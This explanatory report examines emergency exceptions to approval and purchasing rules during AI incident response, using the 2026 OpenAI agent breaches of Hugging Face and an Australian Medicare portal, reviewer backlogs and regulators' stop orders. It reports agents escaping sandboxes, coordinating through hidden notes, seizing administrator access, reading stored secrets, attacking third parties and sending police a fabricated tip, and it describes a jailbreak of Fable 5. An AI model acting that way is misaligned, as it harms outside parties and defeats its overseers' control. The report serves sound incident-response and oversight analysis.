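# Emergency exceptions to procurement and approval rules during AI incident response

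## Which approval and purchasing rules apply during an AI incident?

AI incident response means stopping, investigating and repairing harm done by an artificial intelligence (AI) system, much as organisations respond to a computer break-in or an industrial accident. The organisations that do this work have approval and purchasing rules. An engineer may need a manager's signature before she shuts a model down, and a ministry may have to invite bids before it hires investigators. Such rules are meant to prevent error, waste and abuse of power, and the people who write them usually assume that a short delay does little harm. An emergency exception is a rule that lets someone skip or postpone a normally required step when stated urgent conditions hold.

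Many recent incidents involve AI agents, systems that use tools to do things like run code or send messages with little human supervision. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, and about half reached an outside party. This count comes from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive of the security vendor Mitiga, whose own tally exceeds 80. The disclosed figure is safer because a security vendor has some interest in a high number.

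### What counts as an incident

A serious AI incident, in the broad sense that matters for emergency rules, is an event in which an AI system causes, or comes close to causing, grave harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights. European law is narrower. Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, counts a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system as serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

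- someone dies or suffers grave damage to their health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a disruption, in how it is run or managed, that is both serious and irreversible;
- someone breaches obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the only existing definition it rewrote was "safety component", and the two it added concern company size, so the definition of "serious incident" is unchanged. The word "indirectly" makes that definition broad. If a hospital's triage software ranks a patient too low and a doctor follows the ranking, the software has plausibly led to the harm. But "leads to" seems to require that the harm has happened, so an agent that gets within one step of a power station's controls and then fails would not have caused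 a serious incident in this sense.

In October 2026, three US agencies adopted a different test. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the standards body NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology), the intelligence agency NSA (National Security Agency) and the cyber defence agency CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), defines an incident by what the system did, not by how much damage followed. (US agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in oversight. "Uninstructed"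 means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An action can qualify whether or not it affected anyone outside the company. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, somebody attacks a computer system or its data, whereas in a control incident the AI system itself causes the problem. A control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and the unauthorised operation of physical machinery. As recently as a 2024 exercise reported by SecurityWeek, CISA used a definition in which the incident endangered the AI system or something connected to it.

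The European and American definitions only partly overlap. Suppose a benefits office uses a scoring system that works as designed and unlawfully discriminates against applicants. That could be a serious incident under the AI Act, but it is not a control incident, because no agent departed from its instructions. An agent that escapes its test environment and harms nobody is a control incident but not a serious incident under the Act. If an outsider hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them (a "prompt injection"), the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the attack does not count as a control incident. TechRadar's contributor calls this a blind spot. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Act's reporting duty covered the 2026 incident between OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face but may not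 cover future ones.

Any emergency exception needs a trigger, and these definitions are the obvious candidates. An exception that used the European wording would apply only after someone had been harmed. The American wording would let it apply earlier, but would exclude cases where a criminal was directing the agent.

### From detection to restart

Conventional cybersecurity practice divides a response into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. In the abstract of a workshop talk published by NIST (2026), Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argues that each phase needs rethinking when an attack targets a model or an autonomous agent. A finer division is more useful for approvals because different rules apply at different points. It has eight steps: detect, understand,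 decide, contain, get outside help, notify, repair and restart.

A person or monitoring software must first notice the problem. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 pointed out that tools which watch networks and user accounts may miss a change in a model's behaviour or an agent's unauthorised action. Staff then have to understand what the system did and what it can still reach. Investigators may be unable to reproduce the event because AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions.

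The next step is a decision, and the written rule about who may make it is called decision rights. After that comes containment, which means stopping the harm from continuing, for instance by halting the model, cutting its network access or revoking its credentials (the passwords and keys it uses to enter other systems). The workshop participants warned that isolating a single machine may not be enough, since an agent can have access to many tools and connected services at once.

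The organisation may need outside help, such as forensic investigators or its cloud provider, and it may have to notify people. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if a person has died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would set a much shorter deadline, requiring developers of the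 most capable systems to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident so that the agency could coordinate emergency containment.

Repair means removing the cause by fixing the software, rebuilding systems that the agent tampered with, and perhaps retraining the model. Restarting is a separate decision. According to National Law Review's summary, the American guidance recommends that organisations resume only when their leadership is satisfied with the risk. This amounts to recommending formal approval before restarting, even if the response began without it.

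In practice the steps overlap. A team can cut an agent's network access before it understands much about the incident, and lawyers can draft a notification while engineers rebuild servers. This overlap matters when estimating how much delay a rule adds.

### Four kinds of rule

**Internal sign-off** is the approval that an organisation's own rules require before someone may act. For example, a night-shift engineer might see an agent misbehaving but need a vice-president's approval to take the product offline. Such rules protect against mistaken or malicious shutdowns, which are serious if hospitals or banks depend on the service, and against hasty restarts. The company wrote these rules, so it can change them without outside approval.

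The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now has developers allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on that measure because it is the one most in need of clarification. Allocating ownership of a risk still doesn't settle who may halt a model overnight.

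**Competitive tendering** applies chiefly to public bodies. The buyer invites suppliers to bid and compares them by published criteria, whereas in a direct award it gives the contract to a chosen supplier without competition. Tendering protects taxpayers against favouritism, bribery and inflated prices. During an incident it mainly affects getting outside help, and it matters less if a suitable contract already exists. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at the May workshop saw a need for stronger contract provisions on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities, but this concerns what contracts contain and is not evidence that a tender ever slowed a response to an AI incident.

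**Legal approval of a product, or of a change to it,** protects the public from unsafe goods and from repairs that make matters worse. Some AI systems are regulated products or safety components of them, and EU law can require an independent body to assess such a product before anyone sells it. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* gives August 2028 as the postponed compliance deadline for AI systems subject to product regulation, and December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, in areas such as policing or employment. Much of this constraint therefore does not yet apply in Europe. Once it does, it will probably matter late in a response, because switching a system off seldom needs product approval but switching on a changed version may.

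**A regulator's procedure** sets out what the state must do before it can force a company to act. Depending on the country and the law, officials may have to give the company notice, hold a hearing, obtain the vote of a board or commission, or ask a court for an order. These steps protect against arbitrary power and mistakes, such as closing a business because of a rumour. They matter most when the developer refuses to contain the incident. A procedure can also set a deadline for the authority. Under the EU AI Act, for example, national market surveillance authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a serious-incident report.

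Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider does not have to wait for their permission, so compliance could take only as long as writing an email.

### Four ways around a rule

People use "emergency powers" loosely for several different devices.

An **emergency exception** is written into the rule itself. In many countries, for example, an ambulance driver on an urgent call may pass a red light without asking anyone, if she judges that the conditions are met. This makes the exception quick to use, but the person who acts bears the risk of misjudgement, so a nervous employee may still wait for the signature.

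**Advance authorisation** is permission, given before any incident, to take a defined action if a defined trigger occurs. For example, a parent signs a form before a school trip so that a teacher may use the child's adrenaline pen if the child has a severe allergic reaction. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed something close to this for the US government, with plans for specific AI scenarios that would be activated by predefined "triggers". A company can also build advance authorisation into software, using a monitor that halts an agent if it exceeds a preset limit. The weakness of advance authorisation is that it covers only scenarios that somebody has foreseen.

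A **waiver** is a named official's decision that a rule will not apply in a particular case, as when a dean lets one student enrol after the deadline. Waivers handle unforeseen situations better than forms signed in advance. But the official has to be reachable and hear the case, so during a fast-moving incident a waiver can take as long as the approval it replaces.

**Retrospective approval** is a review, held after an urgent action, that can confirm, correct or reverse the action. For example, a tenant calls a plumber to a burst pipe on Saturday night, and on Monday the landlord decides whether to pay the whole bill. Retrospective approval can accompany any of the other devices, but on its own it gives the tenant no assurance on Saturday night that the landlord will pay.

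### When skipping a step saves time

The critical path of a project is the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another, and its length determines when the project finishes. Shortening a step brings the finish forward only if the step is on the critical path, and only until another chain becomes the longest.

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a city's AI agent for processing benefit claims starts cancelling valid payments, and nobody notices for ten days (240 hours). Staff then spend 12 hours tracing the cause, one hour waiting for a director's signature, and half an hour shutting the agent down, so containment comes 253.5 hours after the cancellations began. Waiving the signature would have cut this to 252.5 hours, a reduction of about 0.4 per cent.

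According to TechRadar, Anthropic said that a fabricated tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Even a full day's wait for a signature would add little more than one per cent to a delay of that length.

With a good monitor, the imaginary city's alarm sounds within five minutes and staff understand the problem 25 minutes later. But the only director who may sign is on a flight, and getting the signature takes six hours. The shutdown takes another half hour, so containment takes seven hours in total, compared with one hour if no signature were needed. Approval rules therefore matter more as an organisation gets better at detection. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop expected some agent failures to unfold faster than human responders can react.

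Elapsed time is also an imperfect measure of harm. If the damage in the slow version doubled every day, the final hour would account for roughly 3 per cent of the total rather than 0.4 per cent, which is still small. If the damage doubled every hour, the final hour would account for half the total.

The result is less obvious when steps run in parallel. Suppose that after containment the city may restart the agent only once an outside firm has checked the city's network and a regulator has approved the repaired agent. Hiring the firm takes 30 days by tender or two by direct award, and the check then takes ten days. The approval takes 60 days on the normal route or 20 on an urgent one.

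| What the city skips or shortens | Network check done | Repaired agent approved | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | day 40 | day 60 | day 60 |
| The tender only | day 12 | day 60 | day 60 |
| The approval only | day 40 | day 20 | day 40 |
| Both | day 12 | day 20 | day 20 |

A city that skips only the tender gives up competition and gets the network check 28 days sooner, but it can't restart any sooner because the approval chain takes longer. The earlier check may still be worth having, for instance if it shows that the agent left itself a way back in. Shortening only the approval by 40 days brings the restart forward by just 20, because the restart then has to wait for the tender.

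## Did internal sign-off slow OpenAI's responses in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face and into a statistics portal belonging to the Australian government. Dated records of both responses show roughly where the time went. Most of it passed before anyone at OpenAI knew there was a problem, and much of the rest was spent working out what the problem was. OpenAI does not describe any case in which a responder wanted to stop something but had to wait for approval. However, a company has little reason to publicise such a case, so this section examines each delay in turn.

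### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent can reach. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal server in May 2026, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed instances of both around that time, but the leaders who had to handle the next stage of the incident, on 5 July, did not know that agents had been using the server as a message board.

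OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told or whether anyone suggested halting the runs. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day as the report, OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The company was a little franker there than in the report, saying that some early signals "should have", rather than "could have", triggered an earlier response.

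On 27 June, a month after the first sighting, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. They saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody had to stop the run. A rule letting them skip approval would have made no difference, because they saw no need to use it. The word "advised" suggests that somebody else had the final say, but OpenAI does not identify that person.

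Staff had noticed the message board at least twice by the end of June, but the people in charge of incident response still had not heard about it.

The agents' traffic then overwhelmed the server, which failed late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident the next day, found that agents had gained administrator control, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running within five and a half hours of the incident being opened. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. The cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

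If sign-off played any part in this episode, there was probably too little of it. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart or what evidence that person needed. A stricter approval step might have prevented the agents' breach of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but only if the approver had known about the message board and the earlier internet access. Otherwise the repair would have looked complete, because responders had closed the hole they knew about.

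### From the alert to the shutdown

Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, over eight days after agents first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's systems. The alert concerned activity inside OpenAI, where agents were now taking over more of the research network. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets (keys and other credentials), gained full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account.

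At first the responders could hardly have known what to stop, because the alert pointed to odd requests from accounts associated with the server, and staff only later connected them with ExploitGym. The hour can't have helped either, since 12:03 UTC was 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI doesn't break down the five and a half hours, so someone may have spent part of them waiting for an approval. But even if the whole period was spent waiting, it would be less than 3 per cent of the 205 hours between the first leak of Hugging Face's credentials and the first attempt to stop the runs. A quicker decision on 19 July would have protected OpenAI's own network, but it would have come too late to help Hugging Face, where the intrusion had ended on 13 July.

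Containment then widened in stages. On 20 July responders linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, informed Hugging Face, blocked all runs of ExploitGym and cut the research sandboxes' outbound network access. By 23 July staff had reported that all workloads of the responsible model family were shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference (any use of a model to produce output) for the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint (a copy saved during training), which staff had found only after the family was reported shut down. More authority would not have stopped that copy sooner, because nobody had realised it was there.

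### The Medicare portal

The Australian case moved more slowly and did less damage. The government said that the portal held aggregate statistics about Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and that the agent accessed no personal information (WBOI, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, 2026). Most of the known dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled those documents in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

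The agent was researching medical spending for an internal OpenAI test when it accessed non-public files at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gives the date as 18 June, which is the date in UTC. WBOI gives 18 July, but this looks like a mistake, since Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) also puts the breach in June.

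Nobody in Canberra or at OpenAI noticed the access at the time. After the Hugging Face affair, OpenAI reviewed the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and by 12 August, 54 days after the access, its security team had documented the incident internally. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later, at 2:42 am on 10 September.

OpenAI explained the second gap by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. This is partly plausible, because the company had to reconstruct from old logs what an agent had done on somebody else's server. But OpenAI did not need many facts to write the email. In it, the company's security team explained how the model had made the server carry out instructions, listed what the model had read and reported no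 evidence of access to patient-level records.

OpenAI had been far quicker in July. It told JFrog about a flaw one day after opening that incident, and it contacted Hugging Face on the same day it found the company's credentials. So OpenAI can evidently approve an outside notification within a day. Urgency probably explains much of the difference, since in July the agents had been active until hours before, whereas the Medicare access had ended long before. Lawyers or executives may also have had to approve the September email, but OpenAI did not mention this in its explanation. During the delay, the flaw in the portal presumably remained open to anyone else who found it.

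The government then added its own delays. OpenAI had emailed an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's cybersecurity team found the email in a "daily sweep" of the inbox at 2:12 pm on Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Initial validation began on Monday. The chief information security officer gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up", analysts in the agency's round-the-clock operations centre worked on the problem overnight, and the team confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

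Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable. OpenAI had emailed a generic inbox, which was a poor choice for reporting that its agent had broken into a government system. But the agency had set up that inbox for vulnerability reports, and the analysts who worked day and night in its operations centre were evidently not watching it. According to WBOI, Gallagher said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until they held a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its email twelve days earlier.

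Information Age's timeline shows nobody waiting for sign-off between the email's arrival and the confirmation of the flaw. OpenAI checked its facts before it told the agency, and the agency checked them again before the news reached the top of government. Informal checks like these take time even when no rule requires anyone's permission. A short provisional warning, of the kind that Article 73 of the EU AI Act allows, would have avoided most of the delay. Publicity was a further complication, because government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready to.

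Australia set up a taskforce to examine whether the government's processes suit cyber incidents involving AI. Cyprus Mail reported that the investigation would also cover why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

### Sorting the delays

The table assigns each interval to its most likely cause. Some of the intervals overlap, so they should not be added up.

| Interval | Length | Most likely cause |
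|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | | |
| First sighting in late May to the incident of 5 July | about 40 days | Warnings did not reach the right people |
| Alert of 27 June to the incident of 5 July | 8 days | Staff judged that the run could continue |
| First leak of Hugging Face credentials to OpenAI's alert | 8 days 7 hours | Detection |
| Alert to the first attempt to stop the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes | Probably understanding |
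| Link with Hugging Face to the full stop of the main model | 5 days | Unexplained |
| **Medicare** | | |
| Access to OpenAI's internal record | up to 54 days | Detection |
| Internal record to email | at least 29 days | Understanding, according to OpenAI |
| Email to first reading | 35.5 hours | Nobody was watching the inbox |
| First reading to confirmation of the flaw | about 4 days | Understanding, over a weekend |
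| Email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 days | Checking first, then slow escalation |

A slow approval could most easily have gone unnoticed in the five days in July and in the month before the Medicare email. Executives expect to be consulted on decisions like stopping all work on a major research model, and OpenAI says its teams reported regularly to executive leadership throughout the response. But responders had already blocked the evaluation and cut the network access by 20 July, so the remaining days probably carried much less risk than the ones before.

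Unclear decision rights are harder to rule out as a cause of delay. OpenAI now promises to "clarify decision rights" for pausing activity, isolating systems, imposing containment, notifying affected parties and approving a restart, which suggests that not everyone understood them before. But OpenAI doesn't attribute any particular delay to confusion about authority. The advice of 27 June is the closest thing to an example.

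Responders also seem to have lacked a good way to find every running evaluation, so permission to stop them all would have been of limited use. OpenAI is developing tools that would let responders find and halt evaluations across the whole company by type of workload, agent or task, which suggests that in July they had to track runs down in a more piecemeal way.

The record behind all of this has obvious gaps. OpenAI wrote the technical report itself, after a response in which outside counsel were key partners. The report concentrates on technical lessons and leaves OpenAI's handling of alignment incidents to a separate review that was still going on. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated independently, but their subject was the models' behaviour. The report's table of events gives times for what agents and responders did, but not for any request to shut something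 down or any manager's answer. An outsider therefore can't tell how long an approval took, or whether it took any time at all.

### The 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI reversed the assumption that its on-call staff had made on 27 June. Software now monitors the agents' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary. Those staff may end the experiment themselves, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

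OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor detects something, so the whole process could take about an hour. It is working on infrastructure that would terminate an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the end goal.

This is advance authorisation with a deadline. An ordinary approval rule lets the agents keep running while people decide, but the new rule leads to a pause if doubt continues. Staff need evidence to keep the run going.

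If the rule had covered the alert of 19 July, responders would have had to pause by 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. But half an hour was apparently not enough that day to work out which runs to pause. The alert of 27 June was genuine, and the responders knew what the agents were doing, so they could not have called it a false positive. On a strict reading of the rule, they would have had to pause the run two weeks before the breach. But the deadline applies only to the most severe alerts, and people who thought the run could safely continue might well have graded this one as minor. Much of the rule's effect therefore depends on OpenAI's severity criteria, which it was still developing in August.

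The pause rule also has no effect if no alert goes off. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". If that is right, a page combined with a 30-minute deadline would have left plenty of time to prevent the breach.

There are reasons to discount the estimate somewhat. It is OpenAI's own, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it. OpenAI's investigators improved the monitor's ability to recognise such behaviour with hindsight, so it may do better on this incident than on the next one. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate alongside the estimate, and a monitor that raises alerts constantly will catch nearly anything. However, the monitors were not running on these evaluations in July, and reading the agents' reasoning would plausibly have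 helped, since some agents wrote openly that they were attacking a third party.

The new rules cover restarting less fully than pausing. OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can approve a restart, but has not yet named a role or the evidence that person would need. This gap may matter as much as the 30 minutes, because the breach followed within days of the restart on 7 July.

### Are human reviewers the bottleneck?

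A pause rule depends on people reviewing the alerts. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies loss-of-control risks, argue that people are losing the ability to keep up. They describe how AI companies are delegating research, review and eventually decisions to their own agents. Using figures Anthropic has reported, they estimate that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Human staff review about 50 a week.

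At that rate, clearing a backlog of 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks, nearly two years. Clearing one week's real flags would take 2,000 weeks, about 38 years.

These sums are correct but a bit misleading. At Anthropic, software first filters and summarises the flags, and people then read some of what is left rather than trying to read every flag in order. How long a serious flag waits depends mainly on whether the filter picks it out. If it does, 50 reviews a week may be enough. If the filter were no better than chance, any given flag would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person, and tripling the number of reviewers would barely change that.

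The agents also don't wait for these reviews. A person reading a transcript on Thursday is checking what an agent did earlier in the week, so a backlog slows detection but doesn't hold up anyone who already wants to shut an agent down. Waiving signatures would not fix this delay, because a missing signature isn't the cause.

Neither of OpenAI's incidents is a clear case of overloaded reviewers. No monitor flags were piling up before the Hugging Face breach, because the monitors weren't running on those evaluations, and people did investigate the alert on 27 June but drew the wrong conclusion. The Medicare incident fits a little better, because a search through billions of runs must have turned up a lot for people to check. A staff shortage could explain part of the month OpenAI spent on validation, though the company hasn't said so.

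People slow down ordinary AI research. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions are idle around 80 per cent of the time, waiting for human input. An agent waiting for instructions mostly does nothing, but during an incident it keeps working while people deliberate, so the same slowness does far more harm. Pistillo and colleagues worry that competition will push companies to remove the human steps altogether, though they note that senior executives and safety committees still make consequential go/no-go decisions.

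The 30-minute rule could create a queue that delays a response, or at least delays work. Suppose a company had Anthropic's 100,000 flags a week and one in a thousand was severe enough to page somebody. At half an hour each, those 100 pages would take 50 hours a week, which an on-call rota could manage. If one flag in a hundred led to a page, the 1,000 pages would take 500 hours, enough to keep three people on duty around the clock, all week, doing nothing but triage. An overloaded team that followed the rule would pause a lot of harmless research. In practice, staff might start to dismiss alerts quickly or raise the threshold for sending them.

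### How published safety frameworks score on escalation

OpenAI is not unusual in having had to tighten its escalation rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve AI developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria derived from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18.

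One criterion covers escalation procedures, including incident response plans. Another covers go/no-go decisions, meaning who decides whether a model may go ahead to development or release, and on what basis. The table shows both for the nine developers named in the paper's discussion of escalation.

| Developer | Escalation procedures | Go/no-go decisions |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 75% | at least 50% |
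| Anthropic | 50% | 75% |
| G42 | 50% | 75% |
| xAI | 50% | 10% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 75% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | at least 50% |
| Naver | 10% or less | at least 50% |
| Cohere | 10% or less | 10% |

OpenAI also scored 75 per cent on go/no-go decisions. Most of these companies had described how to approve a new model in much more detail than how to respond when one misbehaves. The gap was widest at Meta and Microsoft.

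NVIDIA got the top mark partly because it commits to regular safety drills that test its emergency plans. A drill can reveal, before a real incident, that the only person who may order a shutdown can't be reached on weekends. Anthropic commits to developing procedures for incidents, including pausing training and restricting access to a model. xAI describes its responses in more detail, but each step is at the company's discretion. Stelling and colleagues found similar wording in most frameworks, which used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. They could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. Only Microsoft clearly designated the people responsible for particular risks.

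A low score on escalation doesn't imply that a company has a slow approval process. A framework that doesn't cover emergencies contains no signature requirement to waive, but it also doesn't give a night-shift engineer permission to act. Writing down who may stop a model would help her more than an emergency exception, because there is no written rule to make an exception to.

The scores measure what companies have written down, as the authors acknowledge, and practice may be better or worse. They also predate the 2026 incidents. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated a real alert and correctly identified the agents' behaviour, but the run continued.

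## How quickly can a regulator lawfully stop an AI system?

A company may keep a dangerous system running because its staff misjudge the danger, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June, or because it disagrees with the government about whether the system is dangerous. In either case, a public authority may have to force the company to stop the system.

Regulators can lawfully stop an AI system very quickly. Those in Italy, California and Washington have all stopped AI products with orders that took effect at once and skipped steps that often come first. Procedure seems to have caused little delay. Finding out what had happened took longer, and critics of the American order doubt that officials ever did find out.

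### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 20 March 2023 a data breach at ChatGPT affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' personal data. The order took effect immediately and the Garante opened its inquiry at the same time, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), so the Garante acted before it had investigated. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so in practice, as Il Foglio (2023) pointed out, ChatGPT had to become unavailable from Italy.

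The Garante's power to issue the order came from Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets an authority restrict or ban the processing of personal data. A four-member board normally takes such decisions. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) confirms that the president, Pasquale Stanzione, adopted this one alone, under an urgency clause in the authority's rules of organisation, and that the board ratified it on 8 April, nine days later. According to Il Foglio, the order would have lapsed if the board had not confirmed it within a month.

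On 3 April, OpenAI offered to meet. The board heard the company by videoconference on 5 April, six days after the order and three days before ratifying it. OpenAI sent written submissions over the next two days.

The claim of urgency was the weak point. In a post to the Nexa (2023) mailing list, the lawyer Carlo Blengino complained that the president had not explained why the matter was too urgent to wait for a board meeting. His complaint was probably justified. Garante Privacy's *provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) lists false statements about people and the lack of any age check as part of the background to the order, and ChatGPT had had both problems since its launch four months earlier. If the board could meet OpenAI's managers by video within a week, its four members could presumably have met one another within a day or two.

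On 11 April the board listed nine measures that OpenAI had to take. It would suspend the order if the company completed seven of them by 30 April, including a privacy notice, tools for objecting to the use of one's data and an age gate. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) explained that the reasons for urgency would then no longer apply. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order, while the inquiry continued until the decision of 2 November 2024. If the authority had needed to finish its inquiry before acting, OpenAI could have carried on unchanged for 19 months.

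The Garante moved faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot developer. On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it kept them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, again with immediate effect. The Garante gave DeepSeek a chance to answer and still issued the order within two days, so asking first doesn't have to be slow, at least if the regulator sets a short deadline and the company gives an inadequate answer. But an order may be harder to enforce against a company that denies the regulator's authority than against one that offers a meeting.

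### California suspends Cruise

The California case began with a serious injury in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. The DMV's regulations allow it to suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety, and the company can ask for a hearing afterwards. The DMV also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

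That second finding explains much of the delay. According to the DMV, Cruise's staff first showed it a video that ended before the dragging, and it received the full footage only on 13 October. Cruise disputed this, and lawyers it hired to investigate later concluded that staff had played the whole video on 3 October, but over a poor internet connection and without pointing out the dragging. On either account, the DMV went without usable footage for half of the 22 days. It already had the power to skip the hearing, but officials didn't yet know about the dragging, which would have led them to use that power.

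The DMV also did not set an end date for the suspension. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later and had not restarted driverless service in California when General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, so the interim measure was, in practice, final.

### The order that switched off Fable 5

The American government's order of June 2026 was quicker than any of these and reached far more people. Anthropic had released two models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and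 write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon's report set off a scramble in the White House.

Officials phoned Anthropic at 1 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. They gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models and cited a national security threat without giving details, according to an unnamed source in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. The source added that the government had tested and approved Fable before its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the formal letter arrived at 5:21 pm. The binding order therefore came four hours and 21 minutes after the first call, and Anthropic took both models offline within hours.

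The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied export controls to the models, covering every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The government required Anthropic to obtain a licence, which it did not have, before giving any foreigner access. This was not formally a ban, but imposing the approval rule overnight stopped a running system.

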